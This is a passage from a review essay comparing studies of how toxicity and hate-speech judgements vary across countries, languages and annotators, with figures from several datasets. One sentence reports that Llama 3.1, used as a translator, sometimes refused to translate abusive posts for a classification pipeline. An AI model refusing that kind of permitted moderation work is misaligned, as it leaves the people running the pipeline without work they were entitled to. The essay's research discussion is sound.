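The old and new labels matched for 55% of the dialogues. The new raters rejected 475 of the 594 replies originally labeled safe and accepted only 17 of the 501 labeled unsafe. The results don't fit the idea that people outside the West are simply more tolerant of harmful language.

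The comparison has several weaknesses. Classifiers supplied the original labels in the first two categories, which make up half the dataset, and humans checked only 200 of those labels. But this doesn't explain the shift, because the unsafe share rose even more in the other three categories, from 49% to 95%. Counting a three-three tie as unsafe doesn't explain it either, because a majority in each country separately chose "unsafe" in 73% of the dialogues, far above the original 46%. The volunteers also had to give reasons, unlike the original raters, which may have made them look harder for faults.

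The small panels are a more serious problem. Agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.42 among the Indian raters, 0.19 among the Nigerian raters and 0.32 across all six. Kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, but a value of 0.19 still gives little reason to treat three people's majority as Nigeria's view. All six had university degrees, and four lived outside their country of birth. The six volunteers were much stricter than the original labels, but the study can't show how much of this was due to nationality.

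The raters' written reasons are more informative than the totals. In one dialogue, a user asked whether steroids were necessary for a type of pneumonia. The bot admitted it wasn't sure but warned that blood pressure would "skyrocket" without them. Raters objected to such replies because a bot could be wrong about medicine, even when it sounded uncertain. In another dialogue, a user asked who else was human but had no right to life, and the bot answered sarcastically, "Pregnant women according to anti abortion advocates." The original label was "safe", but all six new raters chose "unsafe". One Indian rater wrote, "The bot didn't oppose the user's biased opinion."

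In many of the reasons they gave, the raters treated a bot's failure to challenge a prejudiced or vulgar message as agreement with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that some cultures prefer confronting bad behaviour to tactfully ignoring it, which would be a real difference in annotation norms. A supporter of a single definition could answer that the guidelines banned agreement but not silence, so the raters had misapplied them. Ajayi and colleagues also think the raters missed the sarcasm in the abortion reply, which would make part of the difference a misreading.

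### Global and local harms

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the language model developer Cohere, offers a way to combine local judgement with common standards. The researchers paid native speakers of eight languages to write messages that might provoke a chatbot into a harmful answer. The writers marked each of the 7,419 messages as a global or a local harm. People everywhere recognise a global harm, such as a Spanish question about how many detergent capsules it would take to kill oneself. Recognising a local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge, as with a Filipino question asking why the Badjao, an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out, should not be educated.

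Overall, 34% of the harms were local, with shares ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The writers decided what counted as local, so the range may partly reflect their different ideas of what foreigners know. The English share was above average, at 42%, so developers can't treat English examples as neutral and add exceptions only for other languages.

The researchers also trained a model on each type of harm separately. Training only on local harms reduced harmful answers on global harms by 78%, more than training on global harms did. If that result holds for other models, developers don't have to choose between addressing local and global harms. In *Translating Safety*, a policy paper from the same company, Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) argue that developers need human annotators from many cultures, partly because translated test messages can lose their harmful meaning.

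The Badjao example supports using local annotators, but not the claim that toxicity depends on the audience. Someone who learns who the Badjao are will probably agree that the question is harmful. Local harms in Cohere's sense are hard for outsiders to notice, but a worldwide rule against attacks on ethnic groups would cover this one. Someone who favors one definition can therefore accept all of Cohere's findings and hire local reviewers. Only words like "Paki", which informed people in both countries would still label differently, require more than local reviewers.

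### Minorities within a country

Defenders of a single definition object that a local majority can outvote a minority and remove its protection, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a country, and all its members, but nobody else, consider a certain post toxic. A random panel of three has a 2.8% chance of including at least two members of the group, so the majority label will almost always be "not toxic". Larger panels, the usual way to reduce noise, make a toxic label even less likely. With eleven annotators, the chance of a toxic majority falls to about 0.03%.

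Ajayi and colleagues attribute some differences in their data to cultures that do not support same-sex relationships. They quote no rater condemning a dialogue on those grounds, but a platform that based its local labels on such a norm could delete posts by gay people and keep attacks on them.

The usual reply is that labels should come from the group under attack instead of the nation. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) defends a version of this. It distinguishes offence, which is a personal feeling, from hate, which depends on stereotypes that exist in a society and that individuals can fail to see. The paper cites evidence that white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism, and argues that guidelines can't make up for a lifetime of experience. It recommends using annotators with the relevant background and giving others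 an option to say that they lack it.

Like defenders of a single definition, they think there is a right answer that a majority can get wrong, but they think it depends on the culture and the time. They reject the part of perspectivism that treats every annotator's view as equally valid, since that would give a misogynist's opinion of a sexist post the same standing as a woman's. Their distinction also limits the claims of powerful groups. Americans are more likely than Europeans to take offence at the burning of a US flag, but their offence doesn't make it hate speech.

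Finding the right annotators is difficult. Cercas Curry and colleagues doubt that researchers can recruit someone with the right experience for every post, or even know what experience it requires. In India, caste, religion and gender are intertwined, according to one interviewee in *Think Outside the Data*, so the affected group may be the few people who belong to several groups at once. Asking annotators about their sexual orientation can put them at risk in some countries. *D3CODE* did not collect this data or analyse caste. The groups that most need protection from a majority therefore often can't be identified in the data. Muhumuza and colleagues find that reading abuse aimed at one's own community is psychologically taxing. They call for fair pay, voluntary participation and mental health support, and warn against treating a few recruits as spokespeople for everyone like them.

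### Countries, languages and laws

Even where no minority is persecuted, it is often unclear whose norms count as local. A country contains many communities, and a language may be spoken in dozens of countries. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues combine language and country, which at least separates Ecuadorean from European Spanish, but they call both imperfect stand-ins for culture, citing diasporas as an example. A British reader of Pakistani descent might know both meanings of "Paki". Many people also mix languages in one post, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that such posts do not fit the datasets for individual languages.

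The internet makes this worse because people in London can read a post written in Lahore. Supporters of local labels can give the post a separate label for each audience and hide it only where readers find it toxic, much as Meta restricts some posts in a single country. That works when a post has two large audiences in different places, but not when a mixed audience reads the same thread.

Local law doesn't settle the matter either. It can reflect what a government wants hidden, as in the Vietnamese ministry's demands to Meta, and it can permit insults that most citizens want removed.

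*D3CODE* found clear regional differences in what people call offensive, but its ethics statement warns that a group's tendency to call more or less content offensive "does not necessarily mean that content moderation policies should differ for that group". It also declines to call any culture's labels more correct than another's. Supporters of local labels therefore need a moral premise as well as the data, such as Fleisig and colleagues' claim that those who bear the harm should have the most say. A developer who uses American labels for Nigerian readers needs a reason too, because that choice also favours one group's judgement over another's.

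## The case that language and data explain most of the gap

Both of these positions assume that people in different countries often judge the same post differently. The third position is that they mostly agree, and that models' poor language skills, scarce data and mismatched datasets would lower scores abroad even if everyone agreed on what is toxic. On this view, developers should fund translation and data before national panels of annotators.

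Researchers can test whether language explains part of the gap by improving a classifier's command of Italian without showing it any Italian toxicity labels, for instance by training it on unlabelled Italian text. If its agreement with Italian annotators then rises, that part of the shortfall came from language, because the classifier's toxicity labels still come only from other languages. Adding Italian labels is a weaker test, because the classifier would learn local annotation norms from them as well as vocabulary.

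### Swearing at a washing machine

*Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021) is the best-known example of this view. "Zero-shot" means that the classifier is trained without labelled posts in the test language. Nozza trained multilingual BERT on labelled tweets in English, Italian or Spanish and tested each version in all three languages. The tweets came from competitions on detecting hate speech against immigrants and against women, and these competitions used consistent definitions, labelling schemes and collection methods. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts, out of 100.

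| Test language | Training language | Hate against immigrants | Hate against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Italian | 78 | 81 |
| Italian | English | 59 | 45 |
| Italian | Spanish | 68 | 34 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 63 | 84 |
| Spanish | English | 63 | 55 |
| Spanish | Italian | 67 | 46 |

Labels from other languages worked as well as local ones for tweets about immigrants in Spanish, and somewhat worse in Italian. For tweets about women, they did far worse in both languages. Spanish labels did even worse than English ones on Italian tweets, although Spanish and Italian are closely related.

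Nozza then used a tool that estimates how much each word pushes a prediction towards "hateful". One Italian tweet asked how anyone could break the washing machine, and included the phrase "porca puttana". The words literally mean "pig" and "slut", but Italians use the phrase much as English speakers use "damn it". The classifier trained on English and Spanish labelled the tweet misogynous. Such interjections appeared in 294 of the 1,000 Italian test tweets. That classifier labelled nine of these correctly, while the one trained on Italian labelled 291 correctly.

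When Nozza removed the interjections from the data, scores on Italian rose from 34 to 63 with Spanish training data and from 45 to 66 with English training data. Training on Italian and testing on Spanish barely improved, from 46 to 48, so something else was lowering that score. In another experiment, adding 1% of the Italian training tweets, about 25 of them, to the English and Spanish data raised the score on Italian from 44 to 66. Twenty-five tweets may be enough to teach a classifier that one phrase is harmless, but they are surely too few to convey a country's whole sense of what is offensive.

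The label on the washing machine tweet seems to be a misreading rather than label drift, because drift requires that both sides understand the post. An English speaker who knew the idiom would presumably agree that the tweet didn't attack women. A critic could answer that swearing with a word for a prostitute demeans women whatever the speaker means, and that Italian tolerance of it is itself a cultural norm. Nozza's data can't settle this, because nobody outside Italy labelled the Italian tweets with the idiom explained. The data also exaggerate the problem because the organisers collected tweets by keyword, which helps explain why the interjections appeared in 29% of the Italian test set and 78% of the Spanish one.

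### Which transfers fail

In *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*, Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (2022) repeated the experiment under stricter conditions. They cut every dataset to 2,591 tweets, the size of the smallest, merged the original training and test sets and split them again, and averaged five runs. They counted a transfer as failed if its score was more than 25% below that of a classifier trained in the test language.

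By that standard, eight of the twelve transfers failed with multilingual BERT. Six failed with XLM-R, a larger model trained on much more text. Two of those six concerned immigrants and four concerned women. All six were into Spanish or Italian and none into English, as one would expect if the model handled English best. Five failed with XLM-T, which is XLM-R after further training on about 200 million unlabelled tweets. For hate against women, the score from English to Italian rose from 43 with multilingual BERT to 50 with XLM-R and 61 with XLM-T. None of the three was trained on Italian labels, so the improvement supports the language explanation. But a classifier trained on Italian labels still scored about 90, and XLM-T did slightly worse than XLM-R from English to Spanish on immigrants.

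Reshuffling the data also changed the results considerably. In Nozza's version, multilingual BERT scored 63 on Spanish tweets about immigrants whether it had learned from English or Spanish labels. In the new split, it scored 81 with Spanish labels and 49 with English ones, a gap of 32 points, even though the languages, model and annotators' judgements were the same. Reading the first result as agreement between two cultures, or the second as disagreement, would put too much weight on how the researchers divided the tweets.

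Montariol and colleagues looked for the source of the losses with HateCheck, a set of short sentences that each test one skill. Scores fell most on slurs, by about 15 points for immigrants and 17 for women, when the model was trained on a different language. They also tried to teach the model more about each language through other tasks, such as recognising names and judging whether a tweet is positive or negative. Adding those two tasks together raised the transferred scores for immigrants by 2.5 points on average but lowered those for women by 4.7, so general knowledge of a language evidently doesn't include how people swear in it.

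More unlabelled text from online conversations may raise scores. Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection*, further trained BERT models on forum threads, replies and other conversational web pages before showing them any labels. With German text, the average score on five German test sets rose from 71.9 to 75.0. The gain in English was only 0.3 points, and when the models were also given the labels from all 16 datasets in the study, the overall gain was 0.6. Extra text seems to help most where labels are scarce.

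In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on between 10 and 2,000 labelled posts in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. An Italian model scored 40 with 20 posts, 73 with 200 and 79 with 2,000. Training on English labels first helped a lot when there were few local posts, raising the score with 20 Italian posts to as much as 66, but it hardly helped beyond 200. This looks like a shortage of data that a few days of annotation would fix, although the 200 labels are local, so some of the improvement may come from learning what Italians count as hateful.

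### Fourteen languages

*When Does Hate Transfer?* extends the comparison to 14 languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Korean, Malay, Persian, Spanish, Turkish and Urdu. The researchers took existing datasets, mostly tweets, and cut the larger ones to about 9,000 training posts, half of them hateful. Posts that were offensive but not hateful counted as harmless. They trained Llama 3, an openly available language model, on each language separately and tested every version on all 14, which gave 196 scores.

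The versions trained and tested in the same language scored between 75 for Korean and Chinese and 96 for English. Transfer ranged from nearly perfect to nearly useless. A classifier that had learned from English scored 78 in French, where the French one scored 94. Chinese training and Arabic testing gave 38. From the pattern of scores, the researchers picked out five groups of languages that transferred well to each other:

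- French, Spanish, English and German
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese

They then trained one classifier on the pooled data of each group, or cluster, and another on the data of all 14 languages.

| Test language | Trained on its own labels | Trained on one other language | Trained on all 14 languages | Trained on its cluster |
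|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94 | 78 (English) | 96 | 96 |
| Spanish | 90 | 74 (English) | 95 | 96 |
| German | 90 | 69 (English) | 94 | 95 |
| Hindi | 85 | 85 (Urdu) | 73 | 90 |
| Bengali | 79 | 79 (Urdu) | 66 | 83 |
| Persian | 80 | 80 (Arabic) | 64 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 78 (Indonesian) | 62 | 80 |

Cluster training raised scores or left them unchanged in every language. The paper's text gives an average gain of 5.62 points, but the scores it lists by language show an average gain of about 2.9. Pooling all the languages raised scores for the large European languages and sharply lowered them for Persian, Malay, Bengali and Hindi.

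The lower half of the table is the best evidence here that judgements carry over between languages. Training on Urdu labels gave as good a score on Hindi posts as training on Hindi labels, and with a second model, Gemma 3, it gave a better one, 82 against 75. That would be hard to explain if Urdu and Hindi annotators disagreed about much of what is hateful. The researchers also removed each language in turn from its own cluster's training data. A classifier trained on Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian labels but no Persian ones scored 83 on Persian, against 80 for the one trained on Persian. Persian had only about 1,000 hateful training posts, so a larger number of foreign labels could plausibly work better than a small number of local ones.

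The same check on European languages gave a stranger result. A classifier trained on English, French and German labels together scored 94 on Spanish, compared with 74 for English alone and 68 for German alone. I would expect some gain from pooling, but twenty points is a lot, and the result needs replication before anyone relies on it. The paper also reports a score of 85 for the Hindi-trained classifier in one place and 80 in another, so the Urdu-trained classifier either matched or beat it.

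To see what predicts good transfer, the researchers compared the 182 cross-lingual scores with three properties of each language pair. They used Spearman's ρ, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 to 1.

| Property of the language pair | ρ with the transfer score |
|---|---|
| Linguistic similarity, from a database of grammatical and family features | 0.46 |
| Overlap between the years when the posts were collected | 0.35 |
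| Difference in the number of hateful training posts | −0.19 |

All three correlations are in the direction this view predicts, and the one for language is the strongest. But its ρ of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings (0.46² ≈ 0.21), and the other two account for less. Most of the variation remains unexplained. Indonesian labels worked well on Persian, scoring 79, though the languages belong to different families, while Turkish labels scored only 58 on Arabic.

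The researchers read misclassified posts to find out what else might affect transfer. Indonesian and Malay tweets, for example, both shame people over religious observance and use "dog" and "devil" as insults. The researchers hypothesize that shared culture may explain some of the successful transfers, but they did not measure cultural closeness.

### Translating first

Translate-then-classify tests the view more directly, because the English classifier stays the same while translation quality varies. *Translate, then Detect* compared this method with direct classification in 17 languages. The main comparison was with "out-of-distribution" classifiers, which handle the language but were trained on another kind of data, such as video comments when the test contains tweets. Translation did better in 13 of the 16 languages that had such a classifier. It did better than "in-distribution" classifiers,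 which were trained on data from the same source as the test, in three of seven languages. The scores below are AUCs for the best system of each type.

| Language | In-distribution classifier | Out-of-distribution classifier | Translate-then-classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
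| Ukrainian | none | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | none | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Arabic | none | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The advantage of translating grew with the quality of the translation and the amount of text available in the language. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model that the researchers used as a translator, sometimes refused to translate abusive posts, so those posts never reached the classifier. This cause of failure was unrelated to toxicity judgements. After extra training on translation, the model refused less often in every language, and the AUC rose in 11 of 17. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists related failures, in which the translator drops an insult or adds one.

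These results suggest that many toxicity judgements carry over between languages. Nearly all of the systems that used translation relied on judgements of text in other languages. Even a perfect translation would not change those judgements, so better translation can raise the score only if they usually match local ones.

Two other results support this. *MuTox* (2024), which introduces a dataset and classifier for toxic speech in audio, reports that training with labels in the other languages improved results by just 2% on average over a version trained only on English and Spanish. In one test in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project covering 1,600 languages, a toxicity classifier trained on the same two languages reached an average AUC of 0.82 across 30 languages.

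However, both methods scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, in Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. Four of translation's 13 wins are in these six languages, and a win of 0.44 over 0.42 means nothing in practice. Five of the six share one test collection, which may be at fault. Leaving out all six raises the record to nine wins in ten, but it also removes every Indian language from the evidence.

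AUC also hides differences in how bad a post must be for annotators to call it toxic. Suppose Turkish and American annotators rank posts in the same order of severity, but Americans call the worst 10% toxic and Turks the worst 20%. A classifier that reproduces this order gets an AUC of 1 in both countries, but with the American threshold it would miss half of what Turks consider toxic. So the high AUCs show that people in different places agree on which posts are worse, but not whether they agree on which posts are bad enough to remove.

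### Different datasets as well as different languages

*When Does Hate Transfer?* and *Translate, then Detect* share a more basic problem, because both compare datasets built by different teams. When the language changes, the platform, years, topics, annotation scheme and annotators tend to change too. A classifier trained in the test language learns all of these features together, so its lead over one trained in another language is their combined effect. Both papers acknowledge this.

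Differences between datasets can be large enough to explain a gap without any cultural difference. Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022), who built a German classifier from English labels, give pairs of similar sentences with opposite labels. A post telling Mexicans to stay in their own countries counts as hate in an English dataset, while "We don't want any Russians here!" does not in a German one. Two English datasets disagree in the same way, one labeling an insult to white people as hate and the other not, so such disagreements need not be cultural. The researchers had to match the categories of their English and German datasets before they could measure transfer.

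Classifiers also learn patterns specific to one dataset, which *xList-Hate* (2026) describes as shortcuts that stop working on other data. Röttger and colleagues found that a classifier trained on 2,000 local Arabic tweets scored 70 on further tweets from the same dataset but 26 on the Arabic version of HateCheck. Labelling everything harmless would have scored 23. The drop between the two tests involved no change of language or country, and training on more Arabic labels had lowered the classifier's HateCheck score.

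The figures for the 14 languages hint at something similar. Llama 3, given only a prompt and no hate speech training, scored 82 on the English test set, compared with 96 after training on English labels. So even in English, the model scored 14 points lower when it hadn't seen the dataset's conventions. On the French set the untrained version scored 76, and training on English labels raised that only to 78. In Spanish and German, the untrained version did better than the one trained on English labels. Much of what the classifier learned from English labels was probably specific to the English dataset, and the drop from 94 to 78 in French may be due more to that than to anything French people believe. The paper lists the same definition and categories for both languages, but each collection merges several older datasets, whose annotators may have had different instructions.

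*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed some of these differences by drawing random tweets from a single day in 2022, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and having three trained annotators label each one under the same guidelines. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 9.4% across all the models and places, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck. The way a test set is built can therefore change a score far more than most changes of language do. Part of the drop is label shift, because less than 1% of the random tweets were hateful on average, and random guessing gets an average precision equal to the share of hateful tweets.

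With the platform, date and guidelines held constant, the best classifiers still averaged 23.1% on European languages and 9.3% on the others. A shortage of data outside Europe could explain this gap, but not why English, which has the most hate speech data of any language, scored 10.1%, about the same as Arabic. On English tweets, the best score was 42.9% for India and 12.3% for the United States. Hate is more common in the Indian sample and much of it attacks Muslims, while more of the hate in the American sample is political. The type of hate may affect scores as much as the language does.

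Norms may still play a part. Linguistic similarity, the best predictor of transfer, is hard to separate from cultural similarity, because speakers of related languages often live near each other and share a religion or a history. Hindi and Urdu speakers may agree about what is hateful for the same reasons that their languages are alike. Separating the two would take a test with the same content in every language, such as XHate-999, an English test set translated into five languages and used in *Vicinal Risk Minimization for Few-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer in Abusive Language Detection* (2023).

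Transfer may also succeed mostly on posts that hardly anyone would dispute. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, a classifier trained on Persian flagged a French post that wished death on a "filthy race", and one trained on Spanish flagged Chinese posts that called feminists brainless. The Spanish-trained classifier missed a Chinese post that belittled women through a historical allusion, blaming the Yang family for ruining a Tang dynasty emperor's reputation. Training on Korean, from a country much closer to China, worked better on such posts. A classifier trained on Urdu, using a dataset full of open slurs, did well on blatant abuse in Bengali but missed sarcasm.

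The Spanish classifier probably misjudged this post because it couldn't recognise the story of the emperor, as advocates of the language explanation can argue. But people who understand a post are also most likely to disagree about it when it contains an allusion or a mild insult. Suppose two countries agree on every blatant post and disagree on half of the others. If 80% of a test set is blatant, a classifier that perfectly copies one country's judgements will match the other's on 90% of posts. On a forum where only half the posts are blatant, it will match them on 75%. Test sets collected by searching for slurs resemble the first case, so they can make norms look more alike than they are. Only some of the 14 datasets mark implicit hate, and the researchers could not measure how well it transfers.

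## How far labels differ between countries and between individuals

The few teams that have had people in several countries label the same posts found that the labels differed between countries, but differed much more between individuals in the same country.

### Five countries, one set of posts

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* introduces CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. Five annotators from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled every post "hate" or "non-hate", and the majority vote within each country became that country's label. Everyone read the same definition of hate, based on the United Nations definition, so ordinary insults didn't count.

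All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. One country dissented on another 25.5%, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 18.3%. Average agreement between two countries was higher, at 78.8%, because many pairs still agree when the five do not. Of the ten possible pairs, six agree when one country dissents and four agree in a three-two split:

0.562 × 1 + 0.255 × 0.6 + 0.183 × 0.4 ≈ 0.788.

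Much of the remaining disagreement could be panel noise. To measure this noise, the researchers pooled the 25 labels for each post, drew two groups of five at random, took each group's majority label and counted how often they agreed. They repeated this 100,000 times. The mixed groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

| Panels compared | Agreement | Difference from mixed groups, in points |
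|---|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | 83.7% | +3 |
| United States and Britain | about 82% | +1 |
| Randomly mixed groups | 81% | 0 |
| Average of all ten country pairs | 78.8% | −2 |
| Britain and Singapore | about 77% | −4 |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% | −7 |

An average pair of countries disagrees on about 21% of posts, while two random mixed groups disagree on 19%. The excess over panel noise is about two points on average and about seven for the most distant pair, Singapore and South Africa. Both differences are too large to be chance, since agreement is 2.6 standard deviations below that of the mixed groups on average and 8.4 below for the most distant pair. But the 56.2% figure mostly reflects panel noise rather than cultural difference.

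The mixed groups are an imperfect baseline because they already contain some variation between countries. Suppose 90% of people in country A and 10% in country B would call a post hateful. Two panels of five from A would disagree about 2% of the time, and a panel from A would disagree with one from B 98% of the time. Two panels drawn from a pool of both countries would disagree about half the time, so the test would count half of a purely national difference as noise. The two points are therefore probably an underestimate.

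For Singapore and South Africa, the error is in the other direction. Annotators agreed with others in their own country less in Singapore (Krippendorff's α = 0.34) and South Africa (0.35) than in the United States (0.46), so panels from Singapore and South Africa are noisier than average. For a rough correction, we can assume that the share of people who would call a post hateful varies across posts according to a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions. At these levels of agreement, two panels from Singapore, or two from South Africa, would match on only about 79% of posts. That would leave about five points for the difference between the countries instead of seven.

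The values of α also show how much individuals differ. Two random answers would conflict about half the time in this dataset, and an α of 0.4 means that actual conflicts are 40% rarer, so two people from the same country give opposite labels to roughly three posts in ten. The majority labels of two countries differ on two in ten.

### Who disagreed in CREHate, and about what

Panels from Australia, Britain and the United States agreed with each other more than other pairs did. Agreement fell as the "cultural distance" between countries rose (r = −0.66), as measured by an index built from surveys of national values. Ten pairs are weak evidence for a general rule. The four most distant pairs all include Singapore, so the correlation may mostly reflect how Singapore's panel differed from the others.

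The annotators on that panel differed in several ways besides nationality. The researchers recruited through Prolific in three countries, through Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States and through a service called Tictag in Singapore. People in their twenties made up 3% of the American annotators and 73% of the South African ones. The researchers found no significant effect of age on the labels, but found one for race, gender and education. All the Singaporean annotators were Asian, and 77% of the South Africans were Black, so comparing the countries also partly means comparing races.

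The instructions also matter. They asked annotators to judge posts from their own cultural perspective and to imagine how people of their nationality would see them, which is between giving a personal opinion and applying a rule. This could bring out a shared annotation norm more clearly than a personal question would. It could also make annotators act out a stereotype of their country, and the data can't distinguish these effects.

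The choice of posts made disagreement more likely. The researchers took 980 posts from an older, mostly North American collection and 600 comments from Reddit and YouTube news channels, 150 for each of the other four countries. To choose the 600, they had two local people label a larger pool, then kept equal numbers of comments that neither, one or both had called hateful, so the two had disagreed on a third of them. Pairs of countries agreed on 76% of the 600 and on 80% of the older posts.

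Two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 posts that countries labelled differently and assigned each a likely reason for the disagreement. Ambiguity accounted for 44% of the reasons, and sarcasm was the most common single reason. Subjectivity, which covers opinions on divisive topics, swearing and threats, accounted for 38%. The researchers were guessing at other people's motives, and their first independent guesses agreed only moderately (κ = 0.56). But if many of the ambiguous cases are misreadings, even the two-point excess doesn't come entirely from different norms.

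Panels from four countries labelled a racist joke about planting trees in Harlem as hate, but the South African panel did not. Some of the South African annotators probably didn't know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood of New York. The panel was mostly Black, so unusual tolerance of racism against Black people is a less likely explanation. Annotators were also somewhat less likely to choose "I don't know" for posts from their own country.

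### Twenty-one countries and eight regions

*D3CODE* covers far more of the world than CREHate. Its 4,309 participants came from 21 countries and rated 4,554 English comments. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) analysed these ratings in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. With the lowest step of the scale counted as zero, average scores were highest among participants from the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). They were lowest, at 0.80 in both regions, among those from Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam).

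Twenty-five of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly. The exceptions were Western Europe and North America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian cultural sphere, and the Sinosphere and Oceania. The differences remained when the researchers accounted for participants' age, gender or self-reported social status.

Davani and colleagues then used a multilevel regression, which divides the variation in ratings among its sources. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. Individuals therefore accounted for about eleven times as much variance as countries and regions combined. The rest presumably comes from differences between the comments and from unexplained variation.

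Nearly every pair of regions differs significantly, yet region explains almost none of the variation in ratings. Both can be true because statistical significance depends on the number of people as well as the size of the difference. The ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points. The variance shares imply that a typical person was about 0.8 points from their country's average, while a typical country was only about a quarter of a point from the overall average. Averaging over the 540 or so participants in a region cancels most of the personal variation, so a difference of only about 0.1 points between two regions is significant. Nearly all pairs differ by at least that much, but the highest and lowest regions are only 0.39 points apart.

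Other studies support this ranking. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) analysed crowdsourced ratings in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight datasets of safety ratings, including *D3CODE* and CREHate. They grouped raters into cultural zones based on how people in their countries answer an international values survey, then measured how much of the variance between raters disappeared when a model included each rater's zone.

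An annotator's country explained about 5% of the variation in labels on average, roughly as much as age, gender and, where available, ethnicity together. Country explained 5.2% in *D3CODE* and 0.4% in CREHate. The CREHate result wasn't significant, perhaps because three of its five countries belong to one English-speaking zone. After Saakyan and colleagues accounted for demographic differences, the CREHate figure rose to 1.1% and became significant.

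### What lies behind the individual differences

The 39.5% share for individuals could mean that people hold very different standards, or that many of them answered carelessly. The control questions in *D3CODE* were all harmless sentences, so someone who rated everything as harmless would have passed. However, the researchers also removed people who gave similar answers throughout or finished suspiciously fast.

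A study of Arabic gives better evidence that the differences are real. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled all the comments in that dialect for sexism, using a detailed guide with examples in the same dialect. They still disagreed on 34.1% of the comments.

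| Dialect | Comments labelled sexist by majority vote | Range across the three individual annotators | Comments that split the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 34.5% | 32–36% | 29.5% |
| Saudi | 42.7% | 37–49% | 37.8% |
| Moroccan | 49.2% | 33–55% | 34.8% |

Of two Moroccan annotators who read the same comments, one called a third of them sexist and the other more than half. That 22-point gap is wider than the 15-point gap between the Egyptian and Moroccan majority labels. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Every annotator matched the expected answer on at least 95% of the hidden test comments, and when Bazaid and Zubiaga repeated 96 comments in later batches, annotators gave the same label 93% of the time. The annotators seem to have stable personal thresholds, as the framework in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* would predict for people who differ in strictness.

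The Arabic study can't show label drift between dialects, because each panel labelled only comments in its own dialect. The Moroccan comments may have been more sexist than the others. On a panel of two men and one woman, having one more or one fewer man could also have changed the percentages.

Davani and colleagues tested whether moral values could explain the differences between regions. Participants completed a questionnaire about six values, including Care (concern about hurting others) and Purity (concern about physical and spiritual degradation). Differences in these two values explained a small but significant part of the regional differences. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on Care gave offensiveness ratings 0.14 points higher, compared with 0.05 points higher for Purity.

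These numbers don't support the paper's conclusion that moral values shape judgements far more than geography does. The 39.5% covers every difference between individuals, including how they use a rating scale, and Care accounts for only a small part of it. A country's average Care score had a larger estimated effect (0.27) than an individual's own score. The country effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.087), but with only 21 countries, the estimate is too uncertain to rule it out.

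Regions may also be the wrong unit of comparison. *D3CODE* measures how well people agree with others from their own region and with outsiders, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between a region and the rest. North Americans and sub-Saharan Africans agreed more among themselves than with others, but participants from the Sinosphere did not, so that category probably groups countries that have no common annotation norm.

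### The effect of a written definition

Only half of the participants in *D3CODE* read a definition, so the dataset is a small test of whether clear instructions make labels more similar across countries. Davani and colleagues measured the differences between regions with an F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation expected from noise. It was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it, a drop of about a fifth, so most of the regional difference remained.

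This was arguably a weak test of a single definition. The definition was one sentence about the top of the scale, and it used terms such as "strongly impolite", which people in different countries may understand differently. The CREHate annotators had a definition with examples, and their labels still differed between countries by more than chance. Neither dataset was labelled using the sort of detailed guidelines that raised agreement in the British experiment by Röttger and colleagues, so it remains unclear how far good instructions can close the gap between countries.

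### Contested comments and the Chinese sample

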